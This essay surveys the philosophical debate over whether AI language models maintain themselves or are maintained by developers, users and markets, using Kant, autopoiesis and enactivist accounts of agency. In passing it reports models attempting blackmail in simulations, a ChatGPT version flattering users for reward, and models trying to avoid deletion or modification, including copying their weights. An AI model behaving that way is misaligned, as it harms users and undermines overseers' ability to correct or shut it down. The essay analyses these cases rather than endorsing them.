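# Whether AI models maintain themselves or are maintained by developers, users and markets

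## How AI models persist, and what autonomy and heteronomy mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build these models, run them in data centers and charge for their use. A model stays available as long as people do this work and pay for it. A bacterium or a tree, by contrast, maintains itself by taking in matter and using it to build and repair its parts. Philosophers disagree about how fundamental this difference is and what follows from it.

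The debate over whether AI models maintain themselves uses two old terms. A system is *autonomous*, in this sense, when its own activity produces and sustains the processes that make it up. It is *heteronomous* when something else maintains it or sets the standards for judging it. The distinction matters most to enactivists, cognitive scientists and philosophers who ground mind and meaning in the activity of self-maintaining beings. Some of them conclude that language models are heteronomous. One rival view is that an artifact could maintain itself. Another is that the self-maintaining unit is larger than the model and includes the company and the users. Choosing among these views requires first clarifying what "the model" refers to and what maintaining itself would involve.

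### What a model is and who keeps it going

The core of a model is its weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model responds. In *Where is the Mind?*, a paper on which parts of these systems might count as minds, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe the model, strictly speaking, as an abstract function defined by the weights and the layout of the calculation. Nothing happens until hardware applies that function to text. For each fragment of a conversation, the hardware runs a new pass through the same weights and saves intermediate results in a cache for later passes to use. The cache grows while the weights stay the same, so a running conversation has a history that the file on disk lacks.

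The developer trains the model, first on huge quantities of text and then in further rounds that make it behave like a helpful assistant. Developers and cloud companies both host models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms among the places where customers can reach its Claude models. Some of the money comes from subscribers and some from firms whose software sends requests through an API, a connection between programs. Developers also revise models after release. They eventually retire them, mostly because of cost. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the expense and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models on offer.

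Users can influence whether a model stays available, but they don't make the decision. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after they objected strongly, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The model remained available for about six more months. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February, it said that 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day.

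### Five things that may persist

To ask whether a model "survives" is to ask about at least five things, and each has its own way of ending.

| What may persist | What it is | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored file | The weights, as data on disk | Loss of every copy |
| Running copy | A computation that applies the weights to a conversation | The computation stops |
| Named version | A model that a company offers under a label such as "Claude Opus 3" | The company withdraws the offer |
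| Product line | A series of versions under one brand, such as Claude or GPT | The company stops making successors |
| Behavioral disposition | A tendency to respond in a certain way, such as warmly or at length | No model in use responds that way any more |

Running copies are harder to count than they appear in the table. A data center can route successive messages in a conversation to servers in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip can handle many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin therefore distinguish the physical instance, a particular piece of hardware running the model, from the virtual instance, the model as it takes part in one conversation, regardless of where the hardware is. Some services also switch models partway through a conversation. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose taxonomy Beckmann and Butlin start from, uses "thread" for the sequence that continues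 across such a switch.

Product lines and dispositions have even looser conditions for persisting. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), an experimental study of how a model's statements about itself affect its behavior, includes a self-description in which "I" refers to a whole lineage of versions and successors. On that description, the model survives the loss of individual members and ends only when none are left. A disposition can outlast even a lineage because it can pass from one model to another. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) points out that the same persona can appear in separate sessions, and that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can give it some of the other's tendencies.

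Claude Opus 3 shows that a model can persist in some senses and not in others. Anthropic released it in March 2024 and retired it on January 5, 2026. Anthropic defines a retired model as one that is no longer available for use, and requests to it fail. Yet according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still talk to it on the company's website, and other developers can apply for access. So copies of the version kept running after its official end. The file that stores the model's weights is safer than either the version's official status or the running copies, since Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least the lifetime of the company. Individual conversations with Opus 3 still end, and the Claude line has continued with newer models.

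Anthropic describes Opus 3 as playful and prone to philosophical monologues. That disposition will last at least as long as somebody keeps running the weights, and it might last longer if a later model acquires it. Something a little like this happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that feedback from people who liked its warmth directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This is weak evidence that the *same* disposition survived, since OpenAI may have built a resemblance from scratch. A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Model release notes* record an update on February 10, 2026 that changed the response style of GPT-5.2 Instant without changing its name.

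The words companies use for retiring models mostly describe what they offer customers. When OpenAI lists a model as "shutdown", the model no longer accepts requests through the standard API, though some developers may be able to keep using it by buying dedicated capacity. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but a preview may get only two weeks. These terms of service set when a customer has to switch, but they don't establish whether anything has ceased to exist.

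### Kant's watch and Kant's tree

In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant used a watch and a living thing to contrast things that others maintain with things that maintain themselves. One wheel in a watch can move another but cannot make it. A watchmaker makes all the wheels, guided by an idea of the whole watch. A watch also cannot replace a missing part, correct a manufacturing defect, repair itself when it breaks down or build another watch from raw material.

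A tree does all of this in some fashion. It produces other trees of its kind. It grows, by working up outside matter into a substance that it makes for itself. And its parts keep one another alive: the tree produces the leaves, the leaves feed the tree, and stripping them off again and again will kill it. Kant's summary is that a machine has only "moving power", whereas an organized being also has "formative power", which it passes on to materials that lack it. (Other translations have "force" for "power".)

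Kant calls a thing a natural purpose only if its parts are possible only through their relation to the whole and also produce each other. A watch meets the first requirement, since a balance wheel makes no sense apart from a watch, but it fails the second because its parts don't produce each other. Good design, however intricate, can meet only the first requirement.

The same pages also give an example closer to commerce. A house causes the rent it brings in, but the prospect of rent caused the house to be built. This circle of cause and effect depends on the landlord's idea of future income, and the house makes none of its own bricks. A model that earns the revenue that pays for its servers is part of at least this sort of circle, but that fact alone does not show that the model is like the tree.

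Kant treated the idea of a natural purpose as a guide that human beings need for investigating organisms, but he thought it gave no insight into how nature really produces them. He also thought that no causality known to us was truly analogous to that process.

### Autopoiesis, allopoiesis and control

The Chilean biologists Maturana and Varela (1980) later tried to state the difference without appealing to purposes. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, whose central essay was first published in Chile in 1972, they coined the word *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for self-production. An autopoietic machine is a network of processes that produce components. Through their interactions, those components continuously regenerate the network that produced them, and they make the machine a distinct unit in space with its own boundary. A living cell is the standard example.

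A car is not autopoietic. The processes in a running car do not produce its pistons or axles, which are made elsewhere by processes that do not depend on the car's operation. Maturana and Varela call such machines *allopoietic* because they produce something other than themselves. A car factory produces cars, for example, and a language model produces text. A crystal is a different case because its order consists in how its parts are arranged, and no process of production maintains that order.

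An autopoietic machine subordinates all its changes to keeping its own organization intact, and its operation determines its boundary. For an allopoietic machine, an observer sets the boundary by deciding what counts as input and what counts as output. The five candidates in the table look like an example of observers setting the boundary. An engineer, a subscriber and an accountant could each put the edge of "the model" somewhere different, and nothing in how it operates obviously shows that any of them is wrong.

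Suppose a machine's output affects its environment, which then affects the machine's input. Maturana and Varela hold that anyone who describes this feedback loop is describing a larger machine that includes the environment. If they are right, a loop between a model and its users may not show whether the model itself is self-maintaining. Kant wrote that the parts of an artifact could never produce one another. Maturana and Varela, however, call living things machines and see no reason in principle why people could not design one.

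Varela later treated autopoiesis as one case of a more general property, autonomy. Whitaker (2003), in *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, a lexicon of the theory, traces the terms "autonomy" and "allonomy" to Varela's 1979 book *Principles of Biological Autonomy*. Autonomy literally means self-law, and its opposite, allonomy, means external law, which Varela equates with control. In later work, Varela and his coauthors seem to use "heteronomy" instead of "allonomy". A system is autonomous if it has closure, meaning that its processes depend on one another, recursively, for their own continuation and together make the system a recognizable unit. An autopoietic system must also produce its own components. The wider definition includes systems that are closed in their activity but don't meet this extra condition, and Varela had the nervous system and the immune system in mind.

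Control and autonomy are also ways of describing a system, and sometimes both descriptions fit. A dairy farmer can treat a cow as a device that turns grass into milk, and this description is accurate but incomplete, because the cow is also autopoietic.

### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

A single cell illustrates the remaining terms. Chemical reactions inside a bacterium turn nutrients into the molecules that make up the cell, including its membrane. The membrane holds the reacting substances together; without it, they would drift apart and the reactions would stop. Enactivists call this arrangement *operational closure*, meaning that every process in the system depends on other processes in it and enables others in turn. Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, describes it as a circular process "whose primary effect is its own production".

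Closure in this sense means that the pattern of dependence within the cell is closed. The cell still needs a constant supply of matter and energy from outside.

Varela, Maturana and a colleague, Ricardo Uribe, built a simple version of the idea in a computer simulation in 1974. Particles of a raw material and a few catalysts move around on a grid. Where the two meet, new particles form that can link into chains, and the links decay after a time. Under the right settings, a chain closes into a loop around a catalyst. Raw material can pass through the loop, but the linkable particles can hardly get out, so they build up inside and can fill the gap when a segment of the loop decays. The simulation shows that simple local rules can yield a boundary that repairs itself, but not that the program was alive. Varela wrote that simulations can help a theory of life but cannot reconstitute it.

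A cell's membrane molecules break down and its enzymes wear out, and the cell would fall apart if it stopped replacing them. This is called *precariousness*, which means that the processes in a system would run down if the rest of the system stopped sustaining them. A pebble can sit idle for a million years, but for an organism, Thompson (2004) writes in *Life and mind*, "stasis means death". Weights on a disk look much more like the pebble in this respect, although a conversation in progress does not.

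A cell can repair only so much damage. With too much heat or acid, or too little food, it can't repair damage as fast as it occurs. The conditions in which the cell can survive are its range of *viability*.

When the bacterium is in water where sugar is denser on one side, it tumbles at random until it faces a direction in which its exposure to sugar rises, and then it swims forward. Receptors in the membrane register the concentration, and rotating filaments called flagella propel the cell. What the cell senses affects how it moves, which in turn affects what it senses next. A chemist could describe all of this without using the word "food", because sucrose is the same molecule whether or not anything eats it. Thompson argues that it is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use it to keep going.

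Enactivists find an *own standard* in that relation, meaning a measure of better and worse that follows from what a system needs in order to continue. Moving up the gradient is better for the bacterium than moving down it, whatever a biologist watching would prefer. A thermostat also detects and corrects deviations, but 20 degrees is the right temperature only because someone in the house likes it, and the thermostat would be no worse off if it were set to 12.

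How much this establishes is disputed, and enactivists themselves have changed their position. In 1972 Maturana and Varela held that purpose and function belong to an observer's description and play no part in how any machine works, living or not. By 1997 Varela was writing that organisms bring significance into the world and are "not heteronomously directed", though he still insisted that this implied no teleology. Thompson goes further, saying that living is already a form of cognition. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, objected that such talk confuses cognition with mere adaptation. One can agree with Boden and still hold that the cell has a standard of its own, which requires only that some conditions let it continue and others do not. But this doesn't explain how conditions can be better or worse by degrees, since the cell either continues or doesn't. For the bacterium,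 the degrees come from its ability to respond to a thinning supply of sugar before the supply runs out.

### Two other meanings of "autonomous"

Kant uses "autonomy" and "heteronomy" differently in his moral philosophy. For him, a will is autonomous when it gives itself the law it acts on, and heteronomous when it takes that law from anything else, including the agent's own appetites. A bacterium gives itself no such law, but it is still autonomous in the biological sense. Someone who eats simply because they are hungry acts heteronomously in Kant's sense, but in the biological sense hunger is close to a model case of an organism's own standard, because it arises from what the body needs.

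Engineers use "autonomous" in another sense, for a car or software agent that works without supervision. A coding agent may complete a long task unsupervised and still rely on people for its servers, its revisions and the test of whether it did the job well. Moss maintains itself without completing any tasks. Reports that AI systems are growing more autonomous nearly always use the engineering sense, and don't address the biological question of whether those systems maintain themselves.

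### Habits that keep themselves going

Many enactivists think that habits, as well as metabolism, can give a system standards of its own, so language models' lack of a metabolism does not settle whether they have any. Nail-biting is an example of a habit that helps to sustain itself. A bite leaves a ragged edge, and when a finger or the tongue finds that edge, it prompts another bite. If the person stops for a few weeks, the nail grows smooth, the prompt disappears and the urge weakens. The habit is precarious in roughly the way a cell membrane is, because it lasts only if a process continues, which in this case is a pattern of behavior.

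A habit of this kind brings its own standard of what is good or bad for it, which can differ from the body's. A smooth nail is good for the finger but bad for a nail-biting habit, and smoking sustains the smoker's habit while harming the body. Enactivists are usually less interested in isolated habits like these than in networks of habits, the ways of walking, working and talking that support one another and make up a way of life. A person can sense that a conversation is going wrong even when nothing metabolic is at stake, and on this account the standard comes from the network of habits that the awkward moment disturbs.

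Such a habit is defined only as a pattern of activity that would fade without use and that, when used, renews the conditions it depends on. The definition does not require any particular chemistry, although every familiar example belongs to an animal that also eats and breathes.

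## The view that models are maintained by others

The argument that language models are heteronomous comes in several versions, but most of them share an outline:

1. Only a system that sustains itself under precarious conditions has standards of its own.
2. Other parties produce and sustain a model's weights, its hardware and the service that runs it.
3. Other parties choose the loss or reward that determines how training changes the model.
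4. Therefore, neither the model's viability nor its standards are its own.

The claim about upkeep is mostly common knowledge about the industry. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) adds that a model does nothing to secure its own supplies. A data center needs electricity and has to get rid of heat, much as an animal needs food and has to get rid of waste. But the center's staff and equipment handle both, and the energy supply plays no role in the model's decisions, so the model would stop if the power failed.

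The terms "loss" and "reward" come from training, which begins with random weights. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) gives the example of a model that receives the words "Elephants don't play" and at first rates "purple" as the most likely next word, when the correct word is "chess". The loss is a number that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. A training program works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes those changes and moves on to the next piece of text. In later rounds, people rate the model's answers, and the program uses the ratings as a reward, adjusting the weights to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. At each stage, someone other than the model has decided what counts as a better answer.

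### Three conditions for agency

*Transforming Agency*, published in a journal in 2025, contains the most detailed defense of the view. It uses a test from *Defining Agency* (2009), which Barandiaran also co-wrote, with Di Paolo and Rohde. They collected definitions of "agent" from robotics, biology and philosophy and found that these shared the idea of a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. From this they drew three conditions, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

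Individuality means that the system separates itself from its surroundings. A table, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another, and so on without end. Some systems must therefore draw their own boundaries, as a cell does by making its membrane.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is a source of its interaction with the environment. This is harder to define than it looks. One might say that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. One might look for statistical signs that changes in the agent come before changes in the world, but a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it produce nearly the same data. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on a weaker idea, which they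 express in three equations (slightly simplified here):

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S; T)

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of all conditions that shape how they interact. The equations for S and E are symmetrical, since each changes in response to both. The last line is asymmetrical because the agent's own state changes p, a part of Q, during some interval T. The diver changes the conditions in this way by using leg muscles to turn an interaction with solid ground into free fall, though gravity causes nearly all the motion after that.

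Normativity means that the system regulates its interaction according to norms it generates or sustains. The tremor in Parkinson's disease shows why this has to be a separate condition. The person is an individual, and the movement comes from that person's body, but the tremor can't succeed or fail and isn't something the person does.

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases. The last row of the table adds Barandiaran and Almendros's verdict on language models.

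| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Own norm involved? | Agency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinsonian tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming toward sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
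| Language model | No | Partly | No | No |

The bacterium meets all three conditions because it has to maintain itself. But Barandiaran and colleagues say explicitly that agency is not restricted to living organisms.

### Why language models fall short

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model is not an individual because it neither produces nor sustains itself. People do both, and they also determine the environment in which the model operates. The model's activity also doesn't affect it directly, since conversations leave its weights unchanged.

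They add that it's hard even to say whether the individual would be the text in process, the operations that transform it or the hardware underneath. This is weaker evidence than the lack of self-production. Aspens maintain themselves, even though biologists have trouble saying where one tree ends and the next begins because a whole grove can share one root system.

On normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros claim that a model is not precarious, because it doesn't degrade if it fails to act, and that the loss function that shaped it is "completely extrinsic" to its operations. As evidence, they point out that ChatGPT often fails to notice its errors, although it can usually find them if asked. That evidence is weaker now because, as they themselves report, developers often build planning and self-checking into "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. But better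 error correction would not show whose standard the model is meeting, any more than it does for a thermostat.

Barandiaran and Almendros explain why a model's output looks so purposeful. They call it "purpose-structured", because the model learned from texts that people wrote for their own purposes, and "purpose-bounded", because later training keeps the output within limits that people find sensible. On their account, the model still has no concern about whether it reaches a goal.

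Barandiaran and Almendros are less critical of language models on interactional asymmetry. A chatbot waits for a prompt, but each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so the model partly creates the situation it is responding to. Software that gives a model memory and tools strengthens this effect. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that such systems can partly escape their reactive nature, but hold that without individuality and norms of their own, they still aren't agents.

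They classify language models as automata, which carry out complicated operations without supervision but can't define their own identity or norms. They call a chatbot an "interlocutor automaton" or, less formally, a "library-that-talks". They don't mean to dismiss the models, and they think people who write them off as mere statistics leave both the risks and the benefits unexamined.

### A Kantian version

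Another argument, based on Kant's contrast between the watch and the tree, reaches a similar conclusion but starts from what speech requires. On this view, to speak is to act, and to act is to pursue a goal of one's own. The argument relies on a distinction between three kinds of autonomy. Material autonomy is the ability to organize one's own matter and keep it organized. Cognitive autonomy is the ability to find one's own means to a given goal. Moral autonomy is the ability to reflect on whether the goal is sensible or permissible. A watch has none of these, a bacterium has only material autonomy, a crow that drops a nut on the road to crack it also has cognitive autonomy, and human beings have all three.

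On this account, language models are heteronomous mechanisms. They don't keep themselves in existence, and they didn't set themselves the goal of predicting the next word. That goal also isn't essential to them in the way that survival is essential to an organism. A bacterium that stops maintaining itself soon stops being a bacterium, but a model remains the same model when people put it to quite different uses. On this view, models therefore have no intentions and, strictly speaking, never say anything.

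This argument comes with a test for intention. An interpreter who garbles a threat may have misheard it or may be trying to prevent a fight, but a language model, on this view, can only work or malfunction. This was easier to believe a few years ago. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, describes simulations in which leading models faced conflicting goals and sometimes attempted blackmail or leaked sensitive information, though nobody had trained or asked them to. It's awkward to call a competent blackmail attempt a malfunction, even if one doubts that the model had intentions in the full sense.

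The Kantian version also includes a large concession, that language models have cognitive autonomy. Engineers don't write the rules by which a model works. Its weights start out random, and during training parts of the model take on specialized jobs that nobody assigned. In an early version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, one component apparently learned to work out which noun a pronoun refers to, and engineers discovered this only by examining the finished model. A trained model can also adapt quickly to new tasks. On the Kantian account, models are therefore mechanisms with some of the traits of organisms.

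This is a problem for Kant, who thought that cognitive and moral autonomy came together and that only an organism could have either. If models have cognitive autonomy without material autonomy, a Kantian needs a new reason to think that moral autonomy couldn't also arise in something that doesn't maintain itself. Such a being would come close to a mind independent of any particular body, which dualists have thought possible. Alternatively, language models may be a first small step toward non-biological organisms. Those organisms would pursue goals that nobody had given them, so in Kant's sense they would no longer be artificial.

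The concession may go too far, because a model in training doesn't adjust its own weights. A separate program adjusts them, using data and a loss that the developer chose. Nobody decided which part of the model should handle pronouns, but that doesn't show that the model organized itself, since nobody decides where a river will run either. A language model does differ from a watch, whose maker planned every wheel, because the developer can supply the material and the measure of success without supplying the solution. But the model's upkeep and training objective still come from outside.

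### Who evaluates, and by whose criteria

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has recently taken up the enactivists' question from an engineering perspective. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) divides the problem of a system's "own" standards into whether the system can evaluate its own behavior and whether the criteria for success come from the system or from outside.

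An image classifier trained on labeled photographs can't evaluate its own answers unless someone supplies the correct labels. A traditional planning program can check whether it has reached a specified goal, but the result is only yes or no. A cruise control gets more detailed feedback because it continuously measures how far the car is from the chosen speed. A reinforcement learning system goes further. It receives rewards as it acts and learns to judge a move by its consequences, so it can learn to rate the sacrifice of a chess piece as good because of a win twenty moves later.

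These systems differ greatly in how well they can evaluate themselves, but in each case people supplied the criteria by labeling the photographs, setting the speed or writing the reward function. Researchers have tried to reduce this dependence, for example by rewarding a system whenever it gets better at predicting or controlling its surroundings. Such a system can calculate its own learning progress, but an engineer still decided that learning progress was worth rewarding. Rafiee and Sutton regard this approach as an advance, though they say that full autonomy in the enactive sense "remains unrealized".

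Rafiee and Sutton are too harsh in grouping language models with the image classifier as unable to evaluate their outputs without help. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers using principles written by people, then learns from the revisions. A developer can therefore make a model much better at judging its own work while people still supply the criteria.

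They leave open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent. It might mean keeping a battery charged, the hardware intact or a learned competence in practice. If competence counts, a system could in principle maintain itself through practice while someone else paid for the electricity, much as a habit maintains itself in a body that other processes keep alive.

### Why other-made upkeep doesn't settle whose goals they are

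The conclusion that models are heteronomous combines a claim about upkeep with a claim about goals. Heylighen expresses the first by calling models allopoietic, in Maturana and Varela's sense, and the second by calling them *allotelic*, from the Greek for "other" and "goal", because any goal a model forms is subordinate to one that a user has given it. Heylighen thinks the two claims are connected. An organism has to work to stay alive, and its values come from the drive this gives it. A model has no such work to do, so it has only "acquired preferences", taken from its designers and users.

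Either kind of heteronomy can occur without the other. A sheepdog maintains itself by digesting its food and healing its cuts, but the shepherd sets the purpose of its work. A hospital patient may be an example of the reverse, with their own aims but a body that others keep going. So even if others maintain a model, it takes a further argument to show that its goals are not its own.

The premise about precariousness is supposed to supply that argument. A standard belongs to a system only if meeting it makes some difference to the system. If the system would carry on in exactly the same way whether or not it met the standard, its successes and failures would matter only to onlookers, but a precarious system can't carry on in the same way when it fails.

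This is a good argument that precarious self-maintenance is *enough* to give a system some standards of its own, but the premise is the stronger claim that nothing else is enough. Barandiaran and colleagues reach it more or less by elimination. The laws of nature can't supply norms, because a planet can't fail to obey them. An observer's judgments can't supply them either, because those standards belong to the observer, not the system. That leaves the system's own organization. The clearest case of an organization that generates norms is one that has to keep itself going, but there could be others. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) defines norms by behavior and derives tests for any group of interacting agents, whether or not anything is at stake for them. An enactivist can reply that agents might follow and enforce a norm that matters to none of them. That seems right, given what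 enactivists mean by a standard of one's own, but it also suggests that the premise is partly a decision about how to use the word "own".

Enactivists disagree about how strict the premise should be. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) contrasts a strong form of enactivism, which ties autonomy to metabolism, with softer forms that would accept synthetic self-maintenance. Under the strong form, the case against language models is almost settled without examining one. Barandiaran and Almendros use a softer form, since they allow that a network of habits can be an individual with its own norms. Their verdict therefore depends on how models work, and it could change if models worked differently.

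The fact that developers chose a model's loss and reward doesn't by itself show that the model's standards belong to someone else. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that some norms, such as social ones, come from outside the individual who follows them. Children don't invent table manners, but the manners become a child's own when the child acts on them, can succeed or fail at them, and is somehow affected by the result.

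Heylighen traces the values of animals to natural selection, which no animal chose, and describes reinforcement learning as a more efficient form of the same trial and error. For Heylighen, the important difference is that evolution selected animals for survival, while developers and users select AI for usefulness. But shepherds bred sheepdogs for usefulness too, and sheepdogs still have needs of their own, such as hunger.

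Defenders of the view could replace the premise with a better one, that nothing happens to a model when it fails. A wrong answer doesn't change the model's weights, and a chatbot that is rude to a customer is no worse off afterward, unlike a child whose evening is worse because they were rude at dinner. This premise avoids the problem about origins, but it is another way of saying that the model has no precarious existence. The argument then rests on precariousness alone, and the developer's choice of loss function no longer matters to it.

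Models don't always pursue what their developers meant to reward, either. *How to Count AIs* mentions a version of ChatGPT that learned to flatter users, and even encourage dangerous ideas, because agreeable answers earned rewards. It concludes that AI agents already "promote goals of their own". That may be the right description for a lawyer deciding who should be liable, but it doesn't follow that the goals are the model's own in the enactive sense. Something can depart from its maker's intentions without having goals of its own, as a watch does when it runs fast.

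Another way to decide whose goals a model pursues is to ask who can overrule it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent as autonomous if nobody retains authority over the pursuit of its goals, wherever the goals came from. By this definition, a self-driving car is not autonomous if its owner picks the destination and can cancel the trip. Today's commercial models are not autonomous either, since their developers can override or withdraw them. The definition usefully separates a goal's origin from its ownership, but it makes autonomy depend on other people's powers. A company could make a model autonomous by giving up its authority over it, without changing the model's weights. Enactivists are asking about a property that the model itself would need to have.

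### What changes when models have memory and tools

Some of the case against language models applies to a kind of product that is no longer typical. Barandiaran and Almendros say that the basic model has "no internal states" and no memory, and they compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They also list what engineers were already adding to turn models into agents: longer memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and cooperation among several models. Many of these additions were experimental in 2023. *The Shadow Self* (2026), a study of misaligned values in AI agents, treats memory and tool access as normal features of an agent.

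The objection that models are passive has weakened most. *Against Coercion* (2026) points out that chatbots wait for requests because engineers designed them that way, and that engineers are now putting models into systems that run continuously, monitor their surroundings and plan several steps ahead. Suppose an agent watches a company's servers overnight, finds a fault, plans a repair and starts on it. It is changing the conditions of its later interactions, as the equation for p describes. Someone else started the agent, but a diver who dives on a coach's orders is still acting.

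Claims that models have no history of their own have weakened too. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, propose a test for agency that doesn't require being alive. An agent's actions must always depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, the range of things it can do and its environment, and must change these factors in turn. By this test a cat is an agent, since it can develop a taste for pushing glasses off tables. A single-celled organism maintains itself but is not an agent, because its reactions seem to depend entirely on what kind of organism it is. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that the language models of 2024 weren't agents yet, but thought that combining a memory system with specialized tools might be a way to build one. Systems with both are now common, so they can't be failed simply because nothing carries over from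 one task to the next, though they may still not pass, since a file of notes may not amount to having learned something as an individual.

Memory also complicates the idea that nothing happens to a model when it fails. The weights stay frozen, as Heylighen says, but an agent with memory can record a mistake and behave differently the next day. If the system includes this memory as well as the model, failure affects it. An enactivist can still answer that recording a mistake does not injure the agent, because the agent is no closer to ceasing to exist.

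*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) defends the older view even for groups of cooperating agents. It argues that giving models different roles and letting them negotiate produces only coordination under protocols people designed. By itself this is another argument from origins, and civil servants also follow procedures they didn't write. Its more serious objection is that such systems don't take part in practices of commitment and accountability. That may well be true, but self-maintenance doesn't require such practices, since bacteria maintain themselves without making commitments.

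Heylighen's prediction that an AI would take no steps to restore its power supply looks less certain than it did. *Against Coercion* holds that current models already try, to a certain degree, to avoid deletion or modification. Such attempts are still not self-maintenance, because a model that copied its weights to another server would depend on someone else to power and repair that server. *OpenLife* (2026), a project on artificial life with language-model agents, sets the more demanding standard that an agent's own activity must contribute to its continued existence.

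The claim that others maintain AI models has hardly changed since the first chatbots. People still build the chips, pay for the electricity and decide which weights to keep, even where models help to train their successors. But this describes how the industry works at present, and the three conditions do not rule out a machine that did this work for itself.

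## The view that an artifact could maintain itself

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has described a machine that would do much of this work for itself. In his blog post *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (2025), he responds to people who doubt that AI could be conscious because AI systems are not autopoietic. Schwitzgebel doesn't see why consciousness should require autopoiesis, but he also thinks engineers could build an autopoietic machine with familiar tools. Readers can assess this second claim without settling anything about consciousness.

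### A robot that orders its own spare parts

The machine is a solar-powered robot that moves toward light when its charge runs low. It walks on two legs and uses a gyroscope and tilt detectors to stay upright. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if it loses power.

The robot also checks itself for faults. If the upper part of its left leg breaks down, it orders a replacement, scans the new part on arrival and rejects it if it isn't compatible. Otherwise, it releases the damaged piece and attaches the new one. It can replace the processors that control it, too. It has three, so it can eject a defective one and run on the other two until another arrives. A plastic shell separates the robot from its surroundings, and internal sensors detect light through cracks, so the robot can identify which sections to replace. Some shipments contain fakes, which look right or carry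 the right label but would ruin the robot if it installed them. As the fakes improve, the robot has to get better at detecting them.

Schwitzgebel tests the robot against the neuroscientist Anil Seth's summary of autopoiesis. The robot maintains a boundary, and Schwitzgebel says it generates its own components at least "in a sense". He calls it *minimally* autopoietic because it does both only in a basic way. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), a draft of a short book, he concedes that such a robot, unlike living things, would not constantly make its own parts at the chemical level. But it might build parts from local materials, he adds, or even manufacture near-duplicates of itself and so start an evolutionary lineage.

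The electromagnets, which Schwitzgebel introduces as a fanciful extra, matter a good deal because they make the robot precarious. Without them, it could stand in a dark cupboard for years without harm, much like the pebble. The robot with electromagnets is still less precarious than a cell, because if the power failed, its modules would lie undamaged on the floor and somebody could reassemble them, which nobody can do with a dead bacterium.

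### Shipments, gaps and levels

One objection is that the robot doesn't produce its parts, because a factory makes them and a courier delivers them. Schwitzgebel replies that people also need vitamins and amino acids that their bodies can't make, and sometimes order them online. The robot could also do a little manufacturing, such as joining three pieces to make a leg.

The comparison with vitamins overstates how far the robot maintains itself. An amino acid is a raw material, which the body builds into proteins with machinery it also built, whereas the robot plugs in a finished processor. Joining three pieces of a leg brings the robot closer to making its own parts, but making a processor takes a chip factory. The robot's self-maintenance depends most on its processors, which do the detecting, ordering and checking, and these are the parts it is furthest from producing. The objection wouldn't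 apply to a robot that ran its own chip factory, and it's hard to see why such a robot would be impossible in principle.

Another objection is that a cell renews itself constantly, whereas the robot only replaces a part now and then. Schwitzgebel doubts that renewal has to be continuous. In case it does, he imagines a robot in an acidic environment that keeps eating away its shell, so the robot has to keep secreting lacquer through tiny tubes. He hardly needs this example, because some bacteria form spores that lie dormant for years with almost no metabolism, and biologists don't conclude that bacteria fail to maintain themselves.

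Schwitzgebel also considers the objection that the robot has only one level of self-production, whereas in a human being the cells, the organs and the whole person all maintain themselves. He sees no reason why autopoiesis should need several levels, and he points out that one could describe the robot's subsystems the same way, or a team of robots that recruits and ejects members. A simpler answer is that a bacterium is a single cell, so requiring several levels could exclude the standard example of autopoiesis.

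### A computer that acts on its owner

Schwitzgebel suggests that one could make a case that even his desktop computer maintains itself. It draws power to stay in the ordered state it needs to work. It monitors itself for errors, updates its operating system and repels viruses. It doesn't order new hardware, but it sometimes acts on him in ways that cause replacement parts to arrive.

The desktop is the example closest to a commercial model. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, subscribers objected and OpenAI restored it, so GPT-4o also affected people in a way that led them to keep it running. If a desktop maintains itself by acting on its owner, perhaps GPT-4o briefly maintained itself by acting on its users.

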